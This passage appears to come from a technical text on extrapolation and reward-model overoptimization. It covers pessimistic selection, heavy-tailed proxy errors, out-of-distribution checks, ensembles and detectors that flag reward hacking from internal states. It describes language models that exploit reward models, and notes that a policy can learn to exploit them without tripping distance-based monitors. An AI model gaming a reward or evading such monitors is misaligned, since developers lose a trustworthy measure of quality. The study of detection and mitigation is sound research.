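A judge makes n comparisons. All but one are between answers 1 and 2, and they show only how much the summary is worth. The remaining comparison, between answers 2 and 3, is the only evidence about invented citations. The judge has a 27% chance of preferring answer 2 in that comparison. If so, the fitted model gives invented citations a large positive weight, and a greedy policy, which picks the answer with the highest fitted reward, chooses answer 1 or 2 and loses at least one point compared with answer 4. Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's expected regret is at least 0.1, however large n is.

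The last column of the table measures how well the comparisons cover each answer. For each compared pair, let d be the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, and let S be the average of the matrices ddᵀ. For a policy π whose answers have average features φ(π), the coverage term is

cov(π) = √[(φ(π) − v)ᵀ (S + λI)⁻¹ (φ(π) − v)].

Here v is a reference point, such as the features of a common answer, and λ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible. The table uses answer 3 as the reference and ignores λ. The term, which is closely related to leverage in ordinary regression, is small if the training comparisons varied the features in which the policy differs from the reference. The coverage condition requires the best policy's term to stay below a fixed limit. The example meets this condition because answer 4 differs from answer 3 only in its summary.

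The pessimistic rule chooses the policy that maximizes a lower confidence bound on its reward:

fitted reward(π) − f × cov(π).

The fitted reward is also measured relative to the reference. The factor f sets the width of the confidence interval. With a suitable λ, f shrinks roughly in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of features. For answer 4, the whole penalty shrinks at this rate. For answers 1 and 2, the coverage term grows in proportion to √n, which cancels the decline in f, so the penalty never disappears. With enough comparisons, the regret of the pessimistic rule becomes small.

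To prove this in general, Zhu and colleagues write regret as the sum of three differences:

1. The best policy's true reward minus its lower bound.
2. The best policy's lower bound minus the chosen policy's lower bound.
3. The chosen policy's lower bound minus its true reward.

The second difference can't be positive, because the rule chose the policy with the highest lower bound. The third can't be positive either if the confidence interval contains the true value. Regret is therefore no larger than the first difference, which is at most 2f × cov(best policy). The data have to cover the best policy, but not every policy the search might consider. A greedy rule lacks this guarantee because it uses the fitted reward in place of the lower bound. The third difference is then the amount by which the fitted reward overrates the chosen policy.

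Zhu and colleagues also show that, when only a problem's coverage is known, no other method can improve on the worst-case regret by more than a constant factor. If the best policy's coverage term doubles, the same guarantee requires about four times as many comparisons.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies these ideas to best-of-n selection. It finds that best-of-n can achieve the lowest possible regret if the developer tunes n and the starting model meets a strict coverage condition, but may fail otherwise. The paper proposes a pessimistic method based on the chi-squared divergence, which is A − 1 in the notation above.

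Chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than KL does. The earlier fake-endorsement example has a lower KL than best-of-10, but its chi-squared divergence is about 10,000, compared with 4.3 for best-of-10.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that the simpler method, best-of-n, is already optimal with a well-chosen n if the goal is to win as many comparisons as possible rather than to maximize average reward. Because best-of-n is still open to reward hacking, the paper also proposes a regularized version whose performance doesn't get worse as n grows. This would help developers who lack the trusted judgments needed to tune n.

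### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty protects against overrated answers depends partly on how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso write the proxy reward as true reward plus an error, X. They call the distribution of X heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t.

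Suppose a policy raises the probability of an error larger than x to 10/x and otherwise leaves the relative frequencies of answers unchanged. This adds at least 10 points to the average error. The table shows how many nats of KL divergence this takes for three error distributions.

| Size of error, x | Heavy tail, P(X > x) = 1/x³ | Exponential tail, P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ | Standard normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
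| 100 | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed error distribution with a finite mean, a policy can get the same gain in proxy reward at less and less KL by producing larger errors less often. If true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a KL near zero can't improve it much. So some policies have enormous proxy reward, almost no KL, and no more true reward than the starting model, and a KL penalty of any strength can't rule them out.

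Under stricter conditions, weakening the KL penalty instead raises true reward without limit. This happens if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a policy that keeps only answers above a score threshold. As the threshold rises, independent heavy-tailed errors bring the average true reward back to its starting level, while sufficiently light-tailed ones let it keep rising.

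Independence is the less realistic condition, and it isn't enough for the score to be right on average at each level of quality. In one of their examples, true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one point of the average and is zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors. As the threshold rises, the average true reward approaches 1 and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the formula implies 1.)

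Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random strings were roughly normal, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that Starling scored very highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

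These results suggest light tails but aren't conclusive, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a light-tailed score doesn't guarantee light-tailed errors. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true reward, the gold score should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because errors and true reward are dependent, though they allow that the reward models in that experiment may have had heavier tails.

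Optimization can fail without heavy tails. In the one-in-a-thousand example, no error exceeds 6 points. Capping the reward would prevent the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, but it wouldn't stop best-of-1,000 from choosing an overrated answer.

### Objections

The proofs of failure show that bad cases exist, but not that trained networks usually fail this way. Zhu and colleagues chose their four answers and comparisons to make the greedy policy fail. Kwa and colleagues doubt that training would normally produce the low-KL policies they describe, and think it more likely that KL and reward would both keep growing. The experiments on reward models are better evidence of how often optimization fails in practice, while the theory helps explain how it can fail when average error is low.

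The guarantees for pessimism are just as hard to transfer to real reward models. When the reward isn't linear in its parameters, Zhu and colleagues' error bound doesn't shrink to zero, even with unlimited data. They note that their rule may not be directly usable with a neural network. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a pessimistic penalty improves on best-of-n in simplified linear and two-layer models, but says the setting isn't meant to be a realistic model of language or reward modeling.

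Pessimism also needs a measure of uncertainty that is large where the errors are large. In the four-answer example, the rule works because the invented citation is one of the reward model's features. If it weren't, answers 1 and 4 would have identical features and get the same penalty. Using an answer's rarity in place of uncertainty fails when the overrated answers are common. In the five-output example, even a search over a limited family of policies cut true reward from 0.31 to 0.04 when the proxy overrated the most common output more than any other.

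Finally, a pessimistic rule excludes real improvements outside the data. Suppose the unfamiliar answers in the first example were worth 6. Best-of-1,000 would then average about 5.0 points, while a rule that excluded every unfamiliar answer would average 3.2. If they were worth 0, excluding them would raise the average from 1.2 to 3.2. If these are the only two possibilities, excluding them is better on average unless the chance that they are worth 6 exceeds 54%. A rule based on a strict lower bound could exclude them even if that chance were 90%, because the bound depends on how bad they might be rather than on their average worth.

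*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) offers a choice between these extremes. It calculates a range of policies, from those with the largest estimated gain to those expected to show an improvement with the most statistical confidence in a later evaluation. The decision maker can then accept more risk for a larger expected gain. But that evaluation reweights recorded outcomes, so it can't assess actions nobody has tried.

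## Checking whether an input lies outside the data

A pessimistic rule needs a way to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Several checks do this by comparing a new input with those in the training data. They need no new outcomes, so an analyst can run them before anyone has built the larger firm or judged the new answer. But because they compare only inputs, they can't reveal errors on familiar ones, such as those caused by a grader's preference for headings and lists.

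### Leverage

Leverage, the measure of distance from the data that explained the widening interval in the two-curve example, depends on the terms of the fitted formula. For a quadratic, those terms form the vector z = (1, x, x²). If Z is the table with one such row for each firm in the sample, the leverage of a new input is

h = zᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹z.

The standard error of the fitted curve at that input is the standard deviation of the noise times √h. For the 100 firms in the two-curve example, the formula becomes

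h = [1 + 3x² + 11.25(x² − 1/3)²] / 100.

The average leverage over the sample is always the number of coefficients divided by the number of firms, which is 0.03 here. Leverage is 0.09 at the edge of the data and about 28 at x = 4. The next table compares the quadratic with two other formulas fitted to the same firms.

| Formula | x = 1 | x = 1.5 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
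| Quadratic | 0.09 | 0.49 | 28 |
| Cubic | 0.16 | 3.2 | about 1,700 |

Leverage at x = 4 is many times the sample average whichever formula the analyst picks, so it works well as a warning. It works less well as a measure of likely error, because the calculation assumes that the chosen formula is correct. Dropping only the x² term cuts the giant firm's leverage from 28 to 0.49.

Leverage also falls as the sample grows. With 31,000 firms between −1 and 1, the quadratic's leverage at x = 4 would be 0.09, although the nearest firm would be as far away as before. Comparing a point's leverage with the sample's average leverage avoids this problem, because both shrink at the same rate.

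Gaps inside the data are harder to detect with leverage. Suppose half the firms have x between −1 and −0.5, the other half have x between 0.5 and 1, and the analyst fits a straight line. Leverage is lowest at x = 0, where there are no firms.

### Unusual combinations

When an input has several variables, the simplest check is whether each one is within its observed range, but this misses unusual combinations. Suppose log deposits and log loans each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a sample of banks, with a correlation of 0.95. A bank at 1.5 for deposits and −1.5 for loans is well inside both ranges, but hardly any bank in the sample combines such large deposits with so few loans.

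The Mahalanobis distance, D, takes the correlation into account. If m is the vector of means and V the covariance matrix, then

D² = (x − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − m).

For two variables with standardized values u and v and correlation ρ, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is (u² − 2ρuv + v²)/(1 − ρ²). The unusual bank has a distance of 9.5, while a bank at 1.5 on both variables has a distance of 1.5. If the data are roughly normal, 95% of banks have a distance below about 2.4. Evans and Heckman's admissible region was a rougher check of the same kind, which limited each telephone service and the ratio between them.

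In a linear regression with an intercept, leverage equals (1 + D²)/n if the analyst divides by n when calculating the covariances. The two measures therefore rank inputs identically, and both can miss an input that lies in a gap in the data. Suppose half of the earlier dairies make only milk and half make only cheese, with output spread evenly from 0 to 10 tons. A dairy that makes 10 tons of each has a Mahalanobis distance of 5.2, a clear warning. But a dairy that makes 2.5 tons of each is exactly at the mean, so its distance is zero even though no dairy in the data makes both products.

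### The convex hull test

Statisticians had long used the convex hull to define extrapolation, but computing it is impractical with more than a few variables. With n observations and k variables, the hull can have on the order of n^(k/2) faces, or about 10¹⁵ for 1,000 observations and ten variables. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, found a way to test whether a point is inside without computing the hull. An input x is inside if it is a weighted average of the observed inputs, so the test looks for weights w₁ to wₙ such that

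Σ wᵢxᵢ = x, Σ wᵢ = 1, and every wᵢ ≥ 0.

This is a linear program with nothing to maximize. Standard software either finds such weights or establishes that none exist, usually within seconds.

King and Zeng applied the test to research on the effects of democracy. To estimate these effects, political scientists implicitly ask what each autocracy would have been like as a democracy with its other characteristics unchanged. Each row of the data recorded a country's type of government in one year, along with variables such as trade openness, infant mortality and population density. King and Zeng changed the type of government in each row and tested whether the altered row was still inside the hull.

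They also measured how much of the data was nearby, using a version of the Gower distance. This is the difference between two cases on each variable, divided by that variable's range and averaged over the variables. The last column of the table gives the average share of the data within a distance of 0.1.

| Hypothetical change | Cases | Inside the hull | Data nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% |
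| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% |

For changes between autocracy and full democracy, only 28.4% of the cases were inside the hull. An autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside because the data included no autocracies similar enough to Canada. These results depend only on the explanatory variables, so they apply equally to studies of war, growth or state failure that use the same variables.

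King and Zeng also proved that distance from the data limits how far two models can disagree. If two models agree at the center of the data and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂, their predictions at distance d differ by at most (L₁ + L₂)d. Neither cost curve has a slope steeper than 0.10 between x = 0 and x = 4, so their log costs can differ by at most 0.8 at x = 4, and they actually differ by 0.32. The bound grows with distance, which is a reason to be suspicious of predictions far from the data, but an analyst can't calculate it without assuming how steep the curves are outside the data.

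The hull test also places the dairy with 2.5 tons of each product inside the data, because the hull can contain gaps in the data. King and Zeng therefore recommend using the Gower distance as well. They also warn that outliers can stretch the hull. If the sample of 100 firms had included one more firm at x = 4.5, the giant firm at x = 4 would have been inside the hull, with almost no data around it.

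The test can also be too strict. If log average cost really follows a straight line, a line fitted to the 100 firms predicts the giant firm's cost fairly accurately, even though that firm is far outside the hull. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics, King and Zeng (2009) accept that their measures may be too conservative if a model's assumptions are correct, but say that researchers are rarely sure of those assumptions.

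### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists often train a model on measurements from scattered sites and use it to map a whole continent. One global map of soil nematodes included predictions for central Africa, where it had no training data. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a check for such maps that takes account of gaps and of how much each variable matters to the model:

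1. Standardize every variable by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each variable by its importance in the fitted model.
3. Find the distance from the new input to the nearest training input, and divide it by the average distance between training inputs. The result is the dissimilarity index.
4. Calculate the same index for every training input, but measure its distance to the nearest one in a different cross-validation fold. (Cross-validation divides the data into groups, called folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others.)
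5. Discard values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. The largest remaining value is the threshold.

The area of applicability contains every input whose index is at or below the threshold. The model's average error inside this area should be close to its cross-validation error, because cross-validation tested it at similar distances from the training data.

The area therefore depends on how the analyst chooses the folds. If the 100 firms are evenly spaced and the folds are random, nearly every firm has a close neighbor in another fold. The threshold is then so low that a firm 3% larger than the largest in the sample falls outside the area. If each of five folds is a block of firms of similar size, the area extends to firms about 45% larger than the largest in the sample. Blocks also tend to raise the cross-validation error, because the model has to predict across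 wider gaps.

In the preprint of the same paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) tested the idea on simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the cross-validated distances. In one simulation with 50 randomly placed sites, the cross-validation error was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

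They then simulated 500 sites clustered around 50 locations. Cross-validation with random folds gave an error of 0.021 and a small area, where the true error was 0.024. Leaving out whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a larger area, where the true error was 0.043. Each estimate was roughly right for its own area. Meyer and Pebesma point out that the environmental variables largely determined the outcome in these simulations, so most of the error came from gaps in the training data. They expect distance to be less closely related to error when the variables predict the outcome poorly.

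To choose suitable folds, the analyst must know where the model will be used. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that chooses folds so that the distances between test and training sites match those between the places to be mapped and the training sites. For plant diversity in South America, where the sites were clustered, this method gave much lower accuracy estimates than random folds, and they were probably more realistic. But it works only if the sample contains gaps as wide as the distances over which the model must extrapolate. The giant firm lies 3 units beyond the largest observed one, while the whole sample is only 2 units wide, so no choice of folds can imitate that prediction.

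The scale of the variables also matters. Taking the log of a variable doesn't change how a random forest fits the training data, but it changes the distances and can move an input into or out of the area of applicability. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge this and also note that the importance weights have no formal statistical justification.

Another weakness is that a single nearby training input can make a new one look familiar. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, propose counting all the training inputs within the threshold distance. They simulated maps of Europe from 100 sites. With random sites, the true error was 0.10 over the whole map and 0.044 where the count was at least one. With clustered sites, it was 0.11 and 0.078. Accuracy tended to improve as the count rose, so the count added information beyond whether an input was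 inside the area.

The counts aren't comparable between models, because each model has its own threshold. The average count in the training data was 26 for the clustered sites and 15 for the random ones, even though the clustered sites produced the less accurate map. R-bloggers' *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning* (2026) recommends that mapmakers identify places outside the area and either leave them blank or at least report them clearly.

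### Densities and classifiers

Counting neighbors gives a rough estimate of density, meaning how often inputs of a certain kind occur. Kernel density estimation gives a smoother estimate by placing a small bell curve on each training input and averaging the curves. Schumacher and colleagues avoided it because its computing and memory requirements grow quickly with the number of variables.

In 2004 the statistician Giles Hooker proposed comparing the density of the training data, f(x), with a uniform density, u(x), spread over the whole region of interest:

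R(x) = u(x) / [u(x) + f(x)].

R is close to 0 where data are plentiful and equals 1 where there are none, so it detects gaps in the middle of the data, which leverage can miss. However, it gives a firm just beyond the data the same value as the giant firm. If the region of interest in the cost example runs from −4 to 4, R is 0.2 for inputs between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 everywhere else.

To estimate R, an analyst can generate as many artificial inputs from the uniform density as there are real ones, then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's estimated probability that x is artificial is an estimate of R(x). Hooker used decision trees, which can fail if they stop dividing the data too early, because an empty part of the input space is then grouped with a crowded one and its estimated R is too low.

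For text, a developer can train a classifier to distinguish the answers in the reward model's training data from those the language model writes now. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and p is its estimated probability that an answer comes from the current set, then p/(1 − p) estimates how many times as common such answers are now as in the training data. Uniform artificial data are of little use here, because random strings of characters look so unlike a language model's answers that a classifier could separate the two groups without learning which answers are unusual.

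The classifier's overall accuracy can be low even when some new inputs are very unusual. In the earlier fake-endorsement example, where only a tenth of the new answers were unusual, even the best possible classifier would be right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. But it would give each fake endorsement a probability close to 1 of being new, so the developer should look at the scores of individual answers. The classifier can also flag harmless changes, such as British spelling. It needs many new inputs to train on, which a regulator judging one merger doesn't have.

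A classifier is also a fitted model, so it may be wrong where data are sparse. King and Zeng raise this problem for the propensity score, which in their example estimates the probability that a country with given characteristics is a democracy. If democracies and autocracies with the same estimated score still have different characteristics, the analyst can't tell whether there are no comparable countries or the model behind the score is wrong.

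### Inputs with many dimensions

Balestriero and colleagues claim that the hull excludes almost every new input in high dimensions. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point is likely to be inside the hull only if the sample has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. That is roughly 670,000 points for 50 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, the number has more than 600 digits.

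Real data vary in fewer ways than they have dimensions, but this doesn't necessarily keep new points inside the hull. Suppose an analyst adds x² as a second variable in the cost example. The 100 firms now lie on a parabola, and a straight line between any two of them passes above the curve. Every firm of a new size is therefore outside the hull, even one of average size. Balestriero and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of a curve that winds through many dimensions. The chance that a new point falls inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, not on how many ways the data can vary.

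They also tested features from ResNet18, a neural network that others had trained on the ImageNet photographs. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92 | 21 | 0 |
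| ImageNet (photographs) | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Since these are ordinary test images, hull membership can't serve as a warning in high dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that all test images in image classification fall outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". An analyst can still check whether a new input is much farther from the data than ordinary test inputs are.

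When inputs have many irrelevant variables, a relevant change may barely affect the ordinary distance between them. Suppose inputs have 100 independent variables with a standard deviation of 1, and only one of them affects the outcome. Two typical inputs are about 14.1 apart. Moving one of them to four standard deviations from the mean on the relevant variable raises the distance only to about 14.7. Mahalanobis distance doesn't help, because it gives all 100 variables equal weight when they are uncorrelated. When there are more variables than observations, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so Mahalanobis distance can't be calculated without modification.

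One solution is to measure distance in a learned representation, such as the last hidden layer of a neural network, which may have dropped much of the irrelevant variation. Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that closeness in this layer tracked accuracy supports this approach, and some detectors use it on a reward model's internal states. But the network may also have dropped whatever makes an input new. A network trained on the earlier photographs of camels in deserts may recognize camels mainly by the sand. A cow on a beach could then have nearly the same features as a familiar camel, so the distance check would accept it and the network would label it a camel. If a reward model's features record tone and length but not whether a cited source exists, no check based on those features can detect invented citations.

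Measuring distance only along the directions that affect the prediction also removes irrelevant variation. Meyer and Pebesma do a version of this by weighting each variable by its importance. But the weights come from the training data, so a variable that hardly varied there will seem unimportant. A forest trained on one of the three pools of gambles in which the prizes don't vary doesn't use the prizes, so a distance weighted by importance leaves them out too. A lottery with prizes 100 times as large would count as close to the training data, although the forest's prediction for it would be far too low.

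Leverage handles this case better because it is large in any direction in which the training data hardly varied, even if the fitted model doesn't use that direction. But a model with thousands of features has many such directions, and most of them may not matter, so leverage can flag many harmless inputs. The analyst has to decide which unfamiliar directions could affect the outcome, and can't do this from the training data alone.

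These gaps do more harm when a developer optimizes against the reward model. If the developer discards every answer with unusual features and keeps the highest-scoring one left, this favors answers that the reward model overrates for reasons the check doesn't measure.

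## Checking the model itself and buying new labels

Comparing inputs with the training data can show that a new firm or answer is unfamiliar, but not whether the model is wrong about it. To find that out, an analyst has to test the model's predictions or collect new outcomes. Refitting a cost curve takes minutes, while human judges charge for every comparison, so it makes sense to run checks like refitting before paying for new labels.

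### Comparing rival fits

The cheapest check is to fit several formulas that match the data about equally well and compare their predictions at the target. Curves A and B, for example, match closely inside the data but differ by 38% at x = 4. The comparison also shows how far the analyst can extrapolate. If the analyst can tolerate a 10% error, the curves agree closely enough for firms up to about 3.3 times the size of the largest one observed.

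Agreement between rival models is much weaker evidence. A straight line, a linear spline and a ReLU network fitted to data that follow curve A all predict about 0.67 for the giant firm, because they continue the last slope. If B is the true curve, all three predictions are 27% too low. The rivals should therefore include forms that level off and forms that can turn upward.

An analyst can also search for disagreement directly, by forcing the prediction at the target up or down and measuring how much worse the formula fits the data. If the formula is linear in its coefficients, moving the log prediction by Δ adds at least Δ²/h to the sum of squared errors, where h is the leverage of the target. Suppose the quadratic fitted to the 100 firms coincides with curve A. Raising its prediction at x = 4 from 0.67 to 0.92 increases the sum of squared errors by only about 0.4%, while the same proportional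 change at x = 1 would more than double it.

The method of estimation can matter as much as the formula. *Imposing and Testing for Shape Restrictions in Flexible Parametric Models* (Wolff, 2016) uses the Berndt and Wood data, a four-input U.S. dataset that economists often use to test new methods. Economists using standard methods would have rejected the theory that firms minimize cost. When Wolff instead required the theory to hold throughout the region of interest, the data were consistent with it. In the resulting estimates, energy and capital were complements rather than substitutes, so firms would buy less capital when energy prices rose. Elasticities from the standard methods could differ dramatically from these estimates.

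### Ensembles

Developers can estimate a reward model's uncertainty by training an ensemble of several models with different random starting values or data, then measuring how much they disagree about an answer. In 2023, groups led by Coste and Eisenstein each found that ensembles reduce overoptimization. Developers can train a policy against the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two are forms of pessimism, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives from a model that predicts a distribution of rewards instead of a single score.

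Eisenstein's group also found that the members share some errors, which a language model can exploit in all of them at once. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this does to disagreement as a warning. Suppose J members score answers on a common scale, each member's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Then

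variance of the average score's error = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

average disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' scores for the same answer. The table shows the results for five members with σ² = 1. The second column shows how many members with independent errors would be equally accurate.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent members | Variance of the average score's error | Average disagreement |
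|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The last two columns always add up to σ², so among ensembles with equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree least is the least reliable. Adding members doesn't help much either. With a correlation of 0.5 between members, an unlimited number is no better than two independent ones.

Detecting an error that every ensemble member shares requires information from outside the ensemble. If every member overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better. Adding a function g outside the support creates the same problem, but a shared error can also affect familiar answers.

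Afrin and Shihab also show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the highest-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the average score's error. This bound leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt. With five members and K = 1,000, it is 1.7 points if the members' errors are independent and 3.6 if their correlation is 0.9. The bound can fail when the tails are heavier. In the one-in-a-thousand example, using the mean squared error as v gives a bound of 0.7 points, but the selected answers were overrated by 3.8 on average.

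### Gaussian-process variance

Members of an ensemble may happen to agree far from the data, but a Gaussian process with a bell-shaped similarity function always reports high uncertainty there. The analyst chooses a function k that measures how similar two inputs are, and the variance of the prediction at a new input x is

k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k_x.

Here K contains the similarities between training inputs, k_x contains the similarities between x and the training inputs, and s² is the noise variance. The second term is how much the data reduce the initial uncertainty, k(x, x), and it shrinks to zero as x moves away from the data.

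The analyst's choice of k therefore sets a ceiling on the uncertainty. Under curve A, log average cost has a standard deviation of about 6% across the sample. If the analyst uses this as the initial uncertainty, with the bell-curve similarity of the earlier kernel regression, the 95% interval for the giant firm runs from 0.89 to 1.12. The true value is 0.67, so the model is badly overconfident even when its uncertainty is at the ceiling.

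A reward model can use a simpler version, the Bayesian linear head. Let z be the features of an answer and d the difference in features between the two answers in a training pair. The uncertainty of the score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is the sum of ddᵀ over all training pairs, plus λI. This nearly matches the coverage term in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic rule. If the training pairs never differ in length, the uncertainty about length comes entirely from λ, which the developer chooses.

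*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this method with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which switches off random parts of a single model and measures how much its scores vary. The researchers trained the models on data sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small scoring heads beat it when both were trained on the 62,000 comparisons. Both methods did much better when they started from a language model already tuned as a reward model.

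*RewardUQ* studied two models in detail. Their predicted preference probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the error of their upper and lower bounds was below 1 point. A low bound error doesn't show that the bounds are informative, because a model that always gave a range of 0% to 100% would have an error of zero. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks methods by how often they are confident and right. It doesn't test them during reinforcement learning, so these figures describe accuracy on recorded comparisons, not on answers that training has pushed toward high scores.

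Only the differences between a reward model's scores have meaning, so two ensemble members could rank every answer identically and still give scores five points apart. To avoid counting this gap as uncertainty, *RewardUQ* includes a training term that keeps scores centered near zero.

### Detectors that read internal states

Another kind of detector uses the features a network computes before its output. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM to compress each answer into features that predict human preferences and discard other information. They then measured the Mahalanobis distance from each new answer's features to the distribution of features from the starting model's answers. If those features are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so the detector can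 flag any answer farther away than 99% of the starting model's answers would be.

Miao and colleagues tested four language models on 15 data sets. The share of answers flagged was low early in training and later rose sharply. The trained model's answers that GPT-4 classified as reward hacking were far from the starting model's answers, while its other answers stayed close. Euclidean distance didn't separate the two groups well. In a standard reward model, unusual features didn't reliably indicate reward hacking, so developers can't count on this test working with a reward model they already have.

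The 1% threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1% only if the features are normally distributed. To make them approximately normal, Miao and colleagues discarded the starting model's most extreme answers, which shrinks the spread and could push the true rate above 1%. Even at a 1% rate, if one answer in 100 exploits the reward model and the detector catches all of them, about half of the flagged answers will be false alarms, so a rise in the flagged share is more informative than any single alarm. GPT-4 was also checking for known problems, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the results don't show whether the detector would catch a new kind.

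The researchers also subtracted the distance from the reward during training. On one set of prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those from InfoRM alone in 39% of cases, preferred InfoRM's in 16%, and rated the rest as ties. But a language model trained to keep this distance small may learn to exploit the reward model in ways that don't increase the distance. A developer who uses the distance as a penalty therefore needs a separate check for exploitation.

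In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the language model's internal features instead. For each of 100 prompts, they hand-sorted answers produced during training into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones, then compared the average features in the last layer of Llama 3 8B. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploiting answers, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between one of each. The groups differ, but the false-alarm rate depends on how much the individual similarities overlap, which the averages don't show. The researchers also found that the features of the same answer change during training, so a threshold chosen early may not work later.

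Their method feeds these features into the reward model and updates part of it at every step. On a test set of human-style comparisons, accuracy rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% with one language model and 78.6% with another. The updates use no new labels. They treat the highest-scoring answer in each group as better and the lowest-scoring answer as worse. If the reward model overrates padded answers, such updates could reinforce the error.

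### Withholding a region

An analyst can test extrapolation directly by holding out data that lie beyond the training range and have known outcomes. For example, they can fit a cost curve to small firms and test it on large ones, or fit a reward model to answers from early in training and test it on later ones. Random cross-validation doesn't test extrapolation, because it leaves firms of every size in both the training and the test data.

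Suppose curve B is true and an analyst with a very large sample fits a straight line. Random cross-validation shows a systematic error of about 0.6%. Fitting the line to firms below x = 0.5 and testing it on the rest shows an error of 1.8%. This second test still greatly understates the error at x = 4, where the line is 27% too low, because the largest withheld firm is only 1.65 times the size of the largest one used for fitting. With 100 firms, the analyst would probably miss even the 1.8% error, since the average error on the withheld firms would have a standard error of about 3.5%.

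The withheld region must also differ from the training data in the same way as the target does. The Bell System's records for 1978 and 1979 did not meet this requirement, because the company was slightly larger in those years and the court needed the costs of smaller companies. For the forecast intervals across subject pools, withholding whole pools, which often had different lotteries, avoided this problem as far as possible.

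Miao and colleagues' results show how much the choice of test data matters for reward models. A standard reward model built on Llama 2 7B picked the preferred answer in 73.6% of held-out comparisons from one of its own training sources, but in only 57.6% of comparisons from another data set, HelpSteer. InfoRM scored 73.7% and 60.2%, so it led by only 0.1 percentage points on the familiar data but by 2.6 on HelpSteer. Some of the drop in accuracy on HelpSteer may reflect harder questions or different judges rather than extrapolation.

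Testing on late answers can also miss errors when the answers come from an earlier training run. A developer can save those answers, have judges compare them, and use them to test the next reward model. But the next run will push toward whatever the new reward model overrates, which may never have appeared in the earlier run.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses the sorted errors on held-out cases to build an interval for a new case, much as Andrews and colleagues did with whole subject pools. With n held-out cases, the 90% interval is the model's prediction plus or minus the kth smallest absolute error, where k is 0.9(n + 1) rounded up. For 99 cases, k is 90. As with the pools, the coverage guarantee holds for any model, but only if the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones.

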